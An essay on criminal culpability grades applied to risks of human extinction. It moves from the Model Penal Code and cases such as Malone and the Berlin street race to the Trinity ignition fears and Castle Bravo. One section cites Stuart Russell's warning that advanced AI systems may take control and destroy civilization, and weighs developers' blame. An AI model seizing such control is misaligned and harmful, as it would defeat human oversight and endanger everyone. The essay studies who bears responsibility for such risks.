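# Intention, recklessness and negligence in risking human extinction

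## The four grades of fault

In criminal law, how much blame a person deserves for causing a harm depends partly on their state of mind. They may aim at the harm (purpose), foresee it as certain (knowledge), knowingly risk it (recklessness), or fail to notice a risk they should have noticed (negligence). Lawyers call this blame culpability, to distinguish it from the amount of damage done. The four grades developed around ordinary crimes such as killings, assaults and arson, and some lawyers and philosophers now apply them to conduct that could end civilization or kill everyone.

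A microbiologist switches on the exhaust fan in her laboratory. The filter is torn, and a lethal organism blows out over the town and kills forty people. These same events could involve any of the four grades of fault. She acts with purpose if she tore the filter herself because she wanted people in the town to die. She acts with knowledge if she only wants to clear the air before an inspection and would be glad if nobody were harmed, but has no real doubt that the organism will get out and kill. She is reckless if she has noticed that the filter looks worn and thinks the organism might escape, but runs the fan anyway to finish by Friday. She is negligent if she never looked at the filter, though any competent person in her job would have.

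The standard definitions come from section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template for American legislatures. More than two-thirds of US states have adopted it in whole or in part. A person acts purposely when causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow. The drafters wanted legislators to use these terms instead of older words such as "maliciously", which, as H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, had no fixed meaning.

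Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no grade, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough for a conviction. In homicide, the grade determines the offence. A purposeful or knowing killing is murder. A reckless killing is usually manslaughter, but it is murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. A negligent killing is the lesser crime of negligent homicide.

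### The four tests of recklessness

Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. A prosecutor has to meet all four tests in this definition.

The first requirement of recklessness is that the person was actually aware of the risk. The microbiologist who never looked at the filter was not aware of it, however obvious the tear. Nor was a colleague who inspected the filter and wrongly concluded that it was sound. She could not consciously disregard a risk she believed did not exist, so she is at most negligent, and may not be even that if her inspection was careful.

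The risk must also be substantial, a term to which the drafters attached no figure. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, describes a sliding scale on which a less likely harm must be graver before the law will punish someone for risking it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a death might concern the criminal law, although the same chance of a grazed knee does not.

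Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on what the person stood to achieve by taking it. In Robinson's example, the dangers of using dynamite may be justified when builders are clearing ground for a hospital, but not when an explosives club is using it for entertainment. This weighing is part of the definition of recklessness, so it comes before any separate defence, such as choice of evils.

Finally, the conduct must be a gross deviation, so a person can take a risk they should not have taken and still not have behaved badly enough for a criminal conviction. The court judges them on the facts as they knew them and makes some allowance for their situation. The drafters' commentary on negligence would let a court consider that the person was blind or had just had a heart attack, but not their intelligence or temperament.

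Negligence keeps the last three tests and drops awareness. It is enough that the person *should* have been aware of the risk, and the gross deviation then lies in failing to notice it, whereas in recklessness it lies in noticing and going ahead. (Whether anyone deserves blame for a thought that never occurred to them is a matter of dispute.)

Robinson objects that these definitions help courts judge people afterwards but don't help anyone find out beforehand which risks they may take. Someone might create a risk that everybody ought to avoid, be acquitted because of what she happened to know, and leave the public thinking that the risk was acceptable. Robinson would have legislators write two rules, one stating which risks are forbidden and another for judging the people who create them. He allows that people can get some guidance from whether society has commonly tolerated a risk of that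 kind. Even that guidance is missing for an experiment that no one has ever run.

### Dolus eventualis

Civil-law systems such as Germany's divide what the Code calls recklessness into two categories. Someone who foresees that harm is possible and is reconciled to its happening acts with *dolus eventualis*, which German law counts as a form of intention. Someone who foresees the same possibility but trusts that the harm will not happen is only consciously negligent.

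Civil law therefore puts the microbiologist on the intentional side of the line if she looks at the worn filter and thinks "if it gets out, it gets out", but not if she thinks "it has held for years, it will hold today". The Code treats both cases alike because in each she saw the risk and went ahead. The civil-law line seems to capture a real difference in attitude, but it also treats optimists more leniently, and a court usually has to infer the attitude from outward facts, above all how dangerous the act was.

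### Why English law changed its test

English judges have disagreed for decades about whether recklessness requires awareness of the risk. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), the court held that the defendant must have foreseen that the kind of harm in question might follow and gone ahead anyway. Lawyers call this a subjective test because it depends on what the defendant actually thought.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, abandoned it for criminal damage in *Caldwell* (1981). Caldwell had set fire to a hotel and said he had been too drunk to realize that people might be inside. Lord Diplock ruled that a person is reckless if he creates an obvious risk and either recognizes some risk and carries on or gives the matter no thought. The test was objective, because a risk was "obvious" if an ordinary prudent person would have seen it. *Recklessness* (Crosby, 2008) recounts that Diplock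 saw no less blame in failing to think than in seeing the risk and ignoring it, and that he thought it unrealistic to expect a jury to tell the two apart.

Commentators soon noticed that neither half of Lord Diplock's definition covered a person who had considered whether there was a risk and wrongly decided that there was none. No defendant ever won on this point. In one case the accused said he had dealt with the danger, but the appeal court held that he believed only that he had reduced it as far as he could, so he had seen some risk and taken it.

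*Caldwell* caused more trouble in cases where the defendant could not have seen the risk. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl of below-average intelligence was charged with criminal damage. The magistrates dismissed the case because she would not have recognized the danger however hard she had thought, but a higher court held, with open reluctance, that *Caldwell* did not allow that excuse. *Carry on Caldwell*, a case note Seneviratne wrote before the final appeal in the later case of *R v G*, gives the facts of that case. Two boys aged 11 and 12, camping out overnight, lit some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a large wheelie bin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread to the shop and its neighbours and did about £1 million of damage. The trial judge told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted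 them.

In 2003 the House of Lords overruled *Caldwell*. A person is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, Lord Bingham thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict someone because another person would have seen the danger.

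Like the Code, the new English test requires awareness and a version of unjustifiability, but it does not require the risk to be substantial or the deviation gross. Whether taking a known risk is reckless therefore depends entirely on whether it was reasonable to take it. Australia's High Court addressed small risks in *Aubrey*. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, it held that ignoring a "bare possibility" of harm is reckless if the act has no social value (one example was sticking a hay fork into a horse). If the act has even slight value, the possibility must be a real one. This approach sets no fixed minimum probability.

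Crosby thinks the retreat from *Caldwell* went too far. She would excuse the boys, and the girl in *Elliott*, because they lacked the capacity to see the danger. But a purely subjective test also acquits a person who could easily have seen the danger but was too angry or self-absorbed to think about it. She would call that person reckless. Lord Bingham and Crosby disagree about what makes a reckless person blameworthy.

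### What the grades measure

One answer is that people deserve blame for what they choose to do, and the grades reflect how directly a person chose the harm. Someone acting with purpose chooses the harm itself, someone acting with knowledge chooses a course that is sure to cause it, and a reckless person chooses to risk it. This fits *R v G* well, since the boys never chose to endanger the shop. It has much more trouble explaining why negligence deserves blame, since a negligent person hasn't chosen any risk.

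A second answer is that the grades track how little a person cared about others. Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that even a dog knows the difference between being kicked and being stumbled over, and the philosopher Peter Strawson argued that we resent a shove mostly for the attitude behind it, however much it hurts. On this view, inattention can be as blameworthy as a decision, because, as the legal philosopher R. A. Duff held, some failures to notice a danger show the same indifference as knowingly running it. Crosby takes up a similar test from another scholar, Di Birch: if the accused would have done the same thing had he seen the risk, it hardly matters whether he saw it. This test is hard to apply because a jury would have to decide what a person would have done in a situation that never arose.

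The third account looks at how a person responded to reasons, especially how much weight they gave to other people's lives against their own aims. Antill (2022), in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, groups it with the second account and says that most contemporary moral philosophers and criminal-law theorists hold some version of it. Most of them have also assumed that the Code's grades fit it reasonably well. They accept that two reckless people may differ in blame, but suppose that purposeful wrongdoers are generally worse than reckless ones. Antill argues that this is wrong and that reckless wrongdoers will often be worse than purposeful ones.

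His basic case uses three drivers hurrying home. One has no pressing reason to hurry and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is over the speed limit. Another thinks the same, but is late to relieve a babysitter, a reason more than twice as strong. The remaining driver is also late for a babysitter, and breaks the limit on purpose. A little algebra brings out the point. If a person acts for a benefit they value at *R*, while believing that the chance of doing wrong is *p*, then the weight *w* that they give to the wrong must satisfy

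*pw* < *R*, or equivalently *w* < *R*/*p*.

If the idle driver's reason is worth 1, he could have given the wrong a weight of at most 2. The parent who speeds on purpose has *p* = 1 and a reason worth more than 2, so she could have given the wrong a weight above 2 and still have sped. The parent who only suspects that she is speeding could have given it a weight above 4. Antill therefore ranks the idle driver as most to blame, then the purposeful parent, then the parent who merely suspects. The Code ranks the purposeful parent as most to blame.

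These are only upper limits on how much each driver cared about other people on the road. A parent with an excellent reason for hurrying may still care nothing for them. The limit also rises as the probability of harm falls, so running a remote risk reveals little about a person's concern for others unless the harm would be very large.

Antill expects the worst mismatches in homicide. To him, a landlord who leaves an outdated fire alarm in place to save money, knowing there is a 5 percent chance that this will kill at least one tenant, seems closer to a hired killer than most purposeful killers are. He contrasts the landlord with women who kill abusive partners, many of whom saw no other way to escape. His example of negligence is a nightclub owner who neglected to check his emergency exits before a fatal fire. This example fits less well because the court found the owner reckless, but Antill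 replies that the owner would seem just as blameworthy had he only been negligent.

One objection is that someone who harms on purpose treats another person's suffering as a reason *for* acting, which is worse than giving it too little weight as a reason against. Antill answers that people often intend a harm only as a means, and regret it. Someone who pushes a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five others intends the push but may hate doing it, and would gladly use a slower way to save the five if there were one, whereas a person indifferent to human life would not bother.

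He finds some support in experiments by Francis Shen and colleagues, who asked people to rate how much a man was to blame for dropping planks on a bike trail. Across the study's scenarios, participants did not reliably follow the Code's order, and in some they blamed knowing or reckless actors more than purposeful ones. The researchers suspected that people had trouble telling the states of mind apart. Antill points out that the man's motives also changed between versions. In the purposeful version he is angry at noisy cyclists, and in the knowing version he just wants to get on with his carpentry. Participants may have been consistently judging the motives. That is plausible, but a much better test would vary the state of mind while keeping the motive fixed.

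The argument only partly undermines the grades. The Code's order is still right for people who act for the same reason, and Antill too ranks the parent who means to speed as worse than the parent who only suspects that she is speeding. The grades mislead when people's reasons differ a great deal, because unjustifiability is a threshold, so a reckless person whose reasons nearly justified the risk gets the same grade as one who had hardly any reason. Judges can correct for some of this at sentencing. Antill tentatively prefers a new defence for people who acted without ill will, but concedes that it also has problems.

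The four grades of fault, which lawyers developed for single deaths, are hard to apply to extinction. The probability may be so small that few people would call the risk substantial, yet the loss would include everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. Many people may also contribute to the danger, each adding so little risk that they can truthfully say their own part made little difference.

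## Russian roulette and extreme indifference to life

American courts can convict a person of murder for a death he did not want. In a well-known example, *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had shot and killed another during a form of Russian roulette.

James Malone, 17, and William Long, 13, were friends living in the same house. In February 1945, Malone got a revolver and Long supplied a cartridge. That evening, Malone suggested "Russian Poker", a game of chance played with one cartridge in a five-chamber revolver. Long answered, "I don't care; go ahead". Malone put the muzzle against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Malone immediately said he was sorry. Long died two days later.

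The jury accepted that Malone had not meant to kill his friend, yet convicted him of second-degree murder, which in Pennsylvania required malice but no intention to kill. He was sentenced to five to ten years. On appeal he argued that he was guilty of involuntary manslaughter at most, but the court disagreed. Long's death was an accident in that nobody intended it, but Malone had pulled the trigger deliberately. His "uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others" was enough to show malice, even without any hatred of Long.

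The judges said the chance of serious consequences was "at least sixty per cent", evidently because three pulls would try three of the five chambers. Sixty percent is correct if the cartridge was equally likely to be in any chamber and the cylinder advanced one chamber with each pull. If Malone had spun the cylinder before every pull, the chance would have been 1 − (4/5)³, or 48.8 percent. A single pull would have carried a 20 percent chance.

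Malone, however, testified that he had loaded the chamber just to the right of the firing chamber and did not expect the gun to go off. (A cartridge there should fire on either the first pull or the fourth, depending on which way the cylinder turns, so he was mistaken or the cylinder had moved.) Under the Model Penal Code, this testimony would matter more than his lack of ill will, because it amounts to denying that he was aware of any risk. The court did not dwell on it. Malone knew that the gun was loaded, and his suggesting a game of chance suggests he knew it might fire.

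### When recklessness becomes murder

The Pennsylvania judges relied on common-law malice, which the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone illustrated with a man who coolly fires a gun into a crowd. Under the Model Penal Code, "extreme indifference to the value of human life", rather than malice, raises a reckless killing from manslaughter to murder. Section 210.2, which appears in H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, presumes such indifference when the death occurs during certain crimes, such as robbery, arson or kidnapping. Otherwise it offers no test, and a jury has to decide whether the recklessness was bad enough to count as murder.

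Malone's conduct was extreme because he took a 60 percent risk of killing Long for a moment's amusement. The size of the risk and the worthlessness of his reason together showed his indifference to Long's life. A risk of that size would not have been enough by itself. A surgeon may operate knowing that the patient has a 60 percent chance of dying on the table, if the patient will certainly die without the operation, and nobody would call her indifferent to life.

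Antill's inequality, *w* < *R*/*p*, gives a rough idea of how much the reason for taking a risk matters. If the game was worth 1 to Malone and he believed the risk was 60 percent, he must have given Long's life a weight below about 1.7. For a single pull, with a risk of 20 percent, the limit would be 5. Either way, he valued his friend's life at no more than a few minutes of fun, so one pull would have shown almost as much indifference as three. His apology doesn't change this, since a person can be fond of someone and regret their death, yet still have given their safety almost no weight when taking the risk.

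### The Berlin racing case

Malone pointed the gun at somebody else and was in no danger himself. Most people who create a risk of extinction would be among its victims. A German murder case shows how this can make fault harder to judge.

Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men whom the courts call H. and N. raced their cars along the Kurfürstendamm, a busy avenue in Berlin. H. had the less powerful car and was behind. To catch up, he accelerated to at least 160 km/h, more than three times the limit, and drove through a red light at a junction where buildings hid the cross street. He hit a car that had entered on a green light and killed its driver, a 69-year-old retired doctor.

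The trial court had to choose between murder, which requires at least *dolus eventualis* and carries a mandatory life sentence, and negligent killing, which had a maximum sentence of five years (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf, *Developments in German Criminal Law*, 2021). In 2017 the court found that both drivers had foreseen a death and accepted it, and sentenced them to life. No German court had convicted street racers of murder before, according to DW's *Murder verdict partially upheld in Berlin car race death*.

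The Federal Court of Justice overturned both convictions the next year, in BGH (2018), for two reasons. First, the trial court had found an intention to kill only from the moment the drivers entered the junction, when it was already too late to brake, and an intention that forms after the last chance to prevent a death cannot make the killing intentional. Second, a person who knows he is endangering himself may well trust that nothing will happen. The trial court had dismissed this possibility by assuming, without evidence, that people who drive such cars feel as safe as if they were in a tank or a castle.

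In a second trial in 2019, the court imposed the same sentences but based them on better findings. This time it found that H. made his decision about 250 metres before the junction, when he saw the red light and could still have stopped. It also found that he had foreseen the front of his modern car hitting the side of another car. He expected to escape such a crash with minor injuries, but realized that it might kill the people in the other car.

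BGH (2020) upheld H.'s conviction. The judges held that he needed only to have seen death as a possible and not entirely remote result, and that he could be resigned to it while wishing it wouldn't happen. He would have been merely negligent only if he had seriously trusted, rather than vaguely hoped, that nobody would die. The danger to himself has to be measured by the accident he foresaw and that then occurred, not by some other accident in which he might have feared for his life, such as a collision with a lorry.

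H. argued that a crash would have lost him the race, so he could not have accepted one in order to win. The judges answered that he knew he could win only by taking the greatest possible risk, and that he had accepted the possibility of losing everything in an accident as part of that risk. They also gave no weight to his belief that he was an exceptional driver who could always stop or swerve. That belief had no basis, because he couldn't see into the cross street and knew that by the time another car appeared he would be unable to avoid it. In BVerfG (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint, and the conviction stands.

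Some critics doubt that the courts were right about racing drivers' state of mind. Davaanyam and colleagues report that critics compare the thrill of a race to being drunk. One of them, Walter, says it is like trying to form a reasonable thought while looping the loop on a roller coaster. After the crash, H. kept asking how it could have happened, which suggests he had not expected it. Kubiciel and Hoven, by contrast, compare the race to Russian roulette, because a driver who cannot see what is coming leaves it to chance whether anyone dies.

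The reasoning that convicted H. would be hard to use against someone who risked human extinction. H. could accept a stranger's death because he expected to survive the crash, but nobody expects to survive extinction. A scientist who went ahead with a dangerous project could say more convincingly than H. that she would not have done so unless she trusted it to end well.

A prosecutor could reply that some people do put a goal above their own survival. The Federal Court of Justice had already upheld the murder conviction of a driver in Hamburg, and Akte Recht's *Mord im Straßenverkehr* (2019) notes that the chance of getting away mattered more to him than certain survival. The prosecutor could also ask what the scientist's trust was based on. If she knew that she could not stop the process once it went wrong, she was in much the same position as H. on his way to the junction.

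Most of this argument would be unnecessary under the Model Penal Code, which does not distinguish between being resigned to an outcome and trusting that it won't happen. Her own exposure to the risk would matter mainly to whether her indifference was *extreme*.

### Punishing a risk when nobody is hurt

Some German scholars thought the reasoning behind the murder verdicts applied too broadly. If driving like H. shows an intention to kill, then every driver who does the same and hits nobody has committed attempted murder. Yet at the time of the crash, such a driver faced only a fine of up to €500 and a driving ban of up to three months.

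The German parliament dealt with part of this problem in 2017 by making illegal racing a crime. Anyone who takes part in a race now faces up to two years in prison, even if the race endangered no one else. The maximum rises to five years if a driver endangers someone's life, and to ten if he causes a death. The courts require a near miss for the five-year penalty, where someone came so close to harm that only luck saved them.

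Endangerment offences like these matter especially for extinction, because no court could try anyone for having caused it. The law has to apply before the harm occurs, either through such offences or by treating the conduct as an attempt. An offence that required a near miss would not cover an experiment that turned out to be physically incapable of doing harm, even if the experimenters thought at the time that it might kill everyone. A ban on the dangerous conduct itself avoids that difficulty, but legislators must know which conduct to ban, as they did with illegal races, having seen many of them.

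It is also hard to say what is wrong with imposing a risk that causes no harm. If Malone had put the gun away after two pulls, Long would have been unhurt, and neither pull could have killed him because both chambers were empty. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed, and philosophers still disagree. A right against every risk would be far too broad, since anyone who drives to work puts other people in some danger.

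Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because people are better off with a good chance of staying alive than with a poor one. But the 60 percent figure depends on the boys not knowing which chamber held the cartridge. Its position was already fixed, and if Long had got up after the second pull, it is hard to see what he would have lost. John Oberdiek appeals instead to freedom, arguing that a risk takes away options that would otherwise have been safe, such as Long's option of sitting at the counter. A similar objection applies, because Long could still sit there safely during the first two pulls.

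The wrong may lie in what the gambler does rather than in what the victim loses. Malone risked a life that wasn't his to risk, and would have done so even if the chamber had been empty. This seems the most promising explanation of why it is wrong to impose extinction risks, since the people exposed may never hear of the risk and will be no worse off if the catastrophe doesn't happen. But it makes it harder to defend how the law treats two drivers who race in exactly the same way. If one happens to kill somebody, that driver faces a much longer sentence, although both took the same risk with other people's lives.

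### Russian roulette with everyone

At an AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He was referring to the possibility that advanced AI systems will take control and destroy human civilization in the process. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* quotes him as calling the governments' inaction "a total dereliction of duty". His comparison implies that the companies' conduct resembles Malone's, which it does in some respects.

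Uncertainty about the odds does little to excuse the companies. Malone could count the chambers, while estimates of the danger from advanced AI, which doesn't exist yet, are matters of judgment. But nobody calculated H.'s chance of meeting another car either, and the German judges asked only whether he had recognized a death as possible and not entirely remote. Uncertainty does help a developer who honestly believes that the chance is minute, though a large enough harm may make even a minute chance unacceptable.

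The comparison is much weaker on benefits. Malone stood to gain only amusement. The judge at the second Berlin trial said that the drivers had "played with the lives of other people for no reason", according to The Local's *Berlin car racers sentenced to life in prison* (2019). AI may help discover new drugs, and work towards that end is not "uncalled-for" in the way that Malone's game was. Still, a benefit justifies a risk only to the extent that people cannot get it more safely. A company that could develop the same drugs with a less dangerous system can't count their full value in favour of the more dangerous one.

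Consent makes the companies look worse than Malone. Long said "go ahead", though the court gave his words no weight in deciding that the killing was murder. He was 13, and the law does not usually let a person consent to being killed. People can consent to some risk of death, as boxers and surgical patients do, provided they understand the risk and are free to refuse it. The doctor in Berlin, who relied on a green light, had no such choice. The German courts found that his killing was murder partly because H. exploited the fact that he suspected no danger. Most people alive are closer to the doctor's position than to Long's, and using a chatbot is hardly agreement to a risk of extinction.

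But requiring everyone's individual consent would be unworkable, because a single objector could block any new power station or vaccine. Governments therefore decide about such risks on their citizens' behalf. That is tolerable for road traffic, where nearly everyone who bears the risk also travels by road or depends on people who do. It is more questionable for extinction, since no government represents the whole world, and children and future generations have no vote anywhere. Even so, a government's decision comes closer to consent than a decision by the company that expects to profit. Russell's complaint is most persuasive here, because he directed it at governments that had left the choice to the companies.

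The heads of AI companies would die with everyone else, whereas Malone did not risk his own life. As in the Berlin case, this is some evidence that they trust things will turn out well. Russell, however, believes that the chief executives of the main companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone because their investors would fire them. He says that some have told him so privately. If he is right, they can hardly claim to trust seriously that nothing will happen, and would look more like people who have resigned themselves to a danger. This is Russell's account of what the executives think, which is separate from what they have said themselves.

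Finally, Malone alone pulled the trigger. If three boys had each pulled it once, Long would have faced the same 60 percent risk, but each boy could have said that he contributed only 20 percentage points. Several companies, with thousands of employees and investors, are developing advanced AI, and the risk from each may look modest compared with the total.

The Berlin courts faced this problem on a small scale with N., whose car never touched the doctor's. The Federal Court of Justice twice overturned his conviction for murder committed jointly with H., because agreeing to race is not the same as agreeing to kill, and it sent his case back for a third trial. On that reasoning, companies that compete to build a dangerous technology would not share guilt for a death merely because they were competing. Each would answer for its own conduct and for what its own people had accepted. But the rivalry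 counted against H., because the courts treated his determination to beat N. as evidence that he had accepted a stranger's death.

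## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, briefly feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody doubted that Malone's revolver could kill, but the physicists had to find out whether the danger they had thought of was real.

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a group of theorists in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) lists nine people at the meeting, including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make nuclei of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) fuse and release far more energy. He asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen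 in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Bethe stayed behind and did the calculations. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said he thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Later, at Los Alamos, Teller had Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

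### Why the air does not burn

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, dated August 1946. That was thirteen months after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first atomic bomb explosion, in the New Mexico desert. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) wrongly dates the report to six months before the test, though the physicists had done the essential calculations by then. Hawkins and colleagues describe careful work on the question early in the project, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. It is unclear how closely the 1946 text follows the wartime work.

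A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very hard, and in 1946 nobody had measured how often they fuse. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei had the largest plausible chance of reacting when they met, and that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic one.

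On the other side of the comparison, the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The authors called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

*safety factor* = *rate of energy loss* / *rate of energy production*

The reaction dies out if the factor is above 1. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the early calculations gave a factor of 60 at a temperature of 3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees. That was about a hundred times the estimated temperature for igniting deuterium, and an even larger multiple of that of a fission bomb.

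The factor shrank as the temperature rose, which the authors of LA-602 found disquieting. But to heat enough air to the most worrying temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on each side. Even then, X-rays crossing so large a fireball would collide with electrons on the way out and carry off still more energy. (Physicists call this Compton scattering, after the man Oppenheimer had gone to see.)

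The report's conclusion was less confident. As Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, it allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than the report had modelled. It added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might shake the earth and contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

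That basis came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that nitrogen proved less likely to fuse than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require both twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

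### "Three in a million"

The story reached the public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he thought three in a million was too small a chance to matter.

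In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warning that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea. Bethe replied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Horgan has since given the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller than the one Dudley repeated.

It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated Compton's figure. A safety factor of 60 means that the air loses energy sixty times as fast as it gains it, not that the chance of ignition is one in sixty. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no result from which to derive one. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried. Bethe answered that the analysis was definitive and did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities.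 He suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large.

This doesn't fit well with Bethe's reply to Dudley that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. If Compton invented the number, Buck may have reported him correctly. Kent thinks she probably did, since as far as he knows Compton never tried to correct her. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) is more skeptical of her account, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. So it remains uncertain what Compton believed.

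### Reckless about a danger that did not exist

If Buck was right about Compton's belief and Bethe was right about the physics, Compton accepted what he believed was a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, when there was no such chance. Whether that makes him reckless depends on whether we judge recklessness by the probability he believed or by the actual one.

Judged by what he believed, he may well have been reckless, because he was aware of a risk and went ahead. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, and only the needs of the war could have justified that. On this standard, people are judged by what they were willing to do, so the fact that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere doesn't excuse him.

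But judging people by their beliefs alone also makes blame depend on opinions that may be foolish. Imagine that Dudley and Bethe had each ordered an identical bomb test in 1976. By this standard, only Dudley would have been gambling with the planet, although the two tests were equally harmless and he could have read Bethe's arguments. A scientist would also escape blame if he never thought about the danger, or if he talked himself out of believing in it because he wanted to see the bomb go off.

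The true chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a poor standard for judging Compton, because nobody can know it before acting. By that standard he did nothing wrong, since under the Model Penal Code a reckless person disregards a *risk*, and his lawyer could say that there was none. But nitrogen either could sustain the reaction or could not, so the true chance was always either zero or one, and a person's fault would depend entirely on which it was. A team that had made every reasonable check and missed something would be as much to blame as one that had checked nothing.

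The remaining possibility is to ask what a competent person could have concluded from the evidence available in July 1945. The evidence against ignition was strong. Physicists understood the repulsion between nuclei very well, and the calculations left a wide margin even on pessimistic assumptions. But no one had measured the reaction. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. (He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to say so.)

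In Malone's case too, the risk suggested by the evidence differed from the true risk. His first pull of the trigger, on an empty chamber, could not have killed Long, just as Trinity could not have ignited the atmosphere. Yet anyone who knew what Malone knew would have thought the gun might fire, whereas anyone who had followed Bethe's calculation would have thought the atmosphere safe. That makes Malone's first pull much worse than Compton's decision, a difference the true chance of harm can't explain because it was zero in both cases.

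The Code judges recklessness by what a person believed about the risk, and negligence by what the evidence showed about it. If Compton believed the figure, he deserves some blame for being willing to take that chance with everyone's life, but not for endangering anyone, because on the best evidence his colleagues had, he put people at almost no risk.

According to Bethe, Compton saw neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. The head of a large project has to take much of the physics on trust, but Compton can't have been relying on his experts for a probability that none of them had given him.

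### Castle Bravo

The Trinity calculation was right about the danger it addressed, but nine years later the physicists at Los Alamos seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. They exploded it at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

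The bomb used a new solid fuel in which about 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. When neutrons strike lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7, but on the usual account the designers assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing.

The reaction was not completely unknown. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project and the Quest* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a paper, published on the day of the test, that estimated how readily lithium-7 produces tritium. The estimate covered only one way of producing tritium and was about seven times too low. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate within 10 percent of the modern value, based mostly on measurements that already existed.

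This makes the mistake look more like negligence than bad luck, though the reaction was much easier to find after the explosion had shown that something was missing. The true chance of an oversized explosion had been 100 percent. If we judge the designers only by what they believed, they were innocent as long as they honestly trusted their prediction. It is more useful to ask whether they should have looked harder at the lithium-7, given what they could have known and how many people lived downwind.

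LA-602 was better protected against this kind of mistake. Castle Bravo's designers needed an accurate prediction, so an error in either direction would have hurt them. LA-602 didn't need an accurate figure for how readily nitrogen fuses, because it assumed more or less the worst. But a pessimistic figure doesn't help with a reaction that nobody has thought of. Wiescher and Langanke identify one that LA-602 left out, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. It didn't ignite the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

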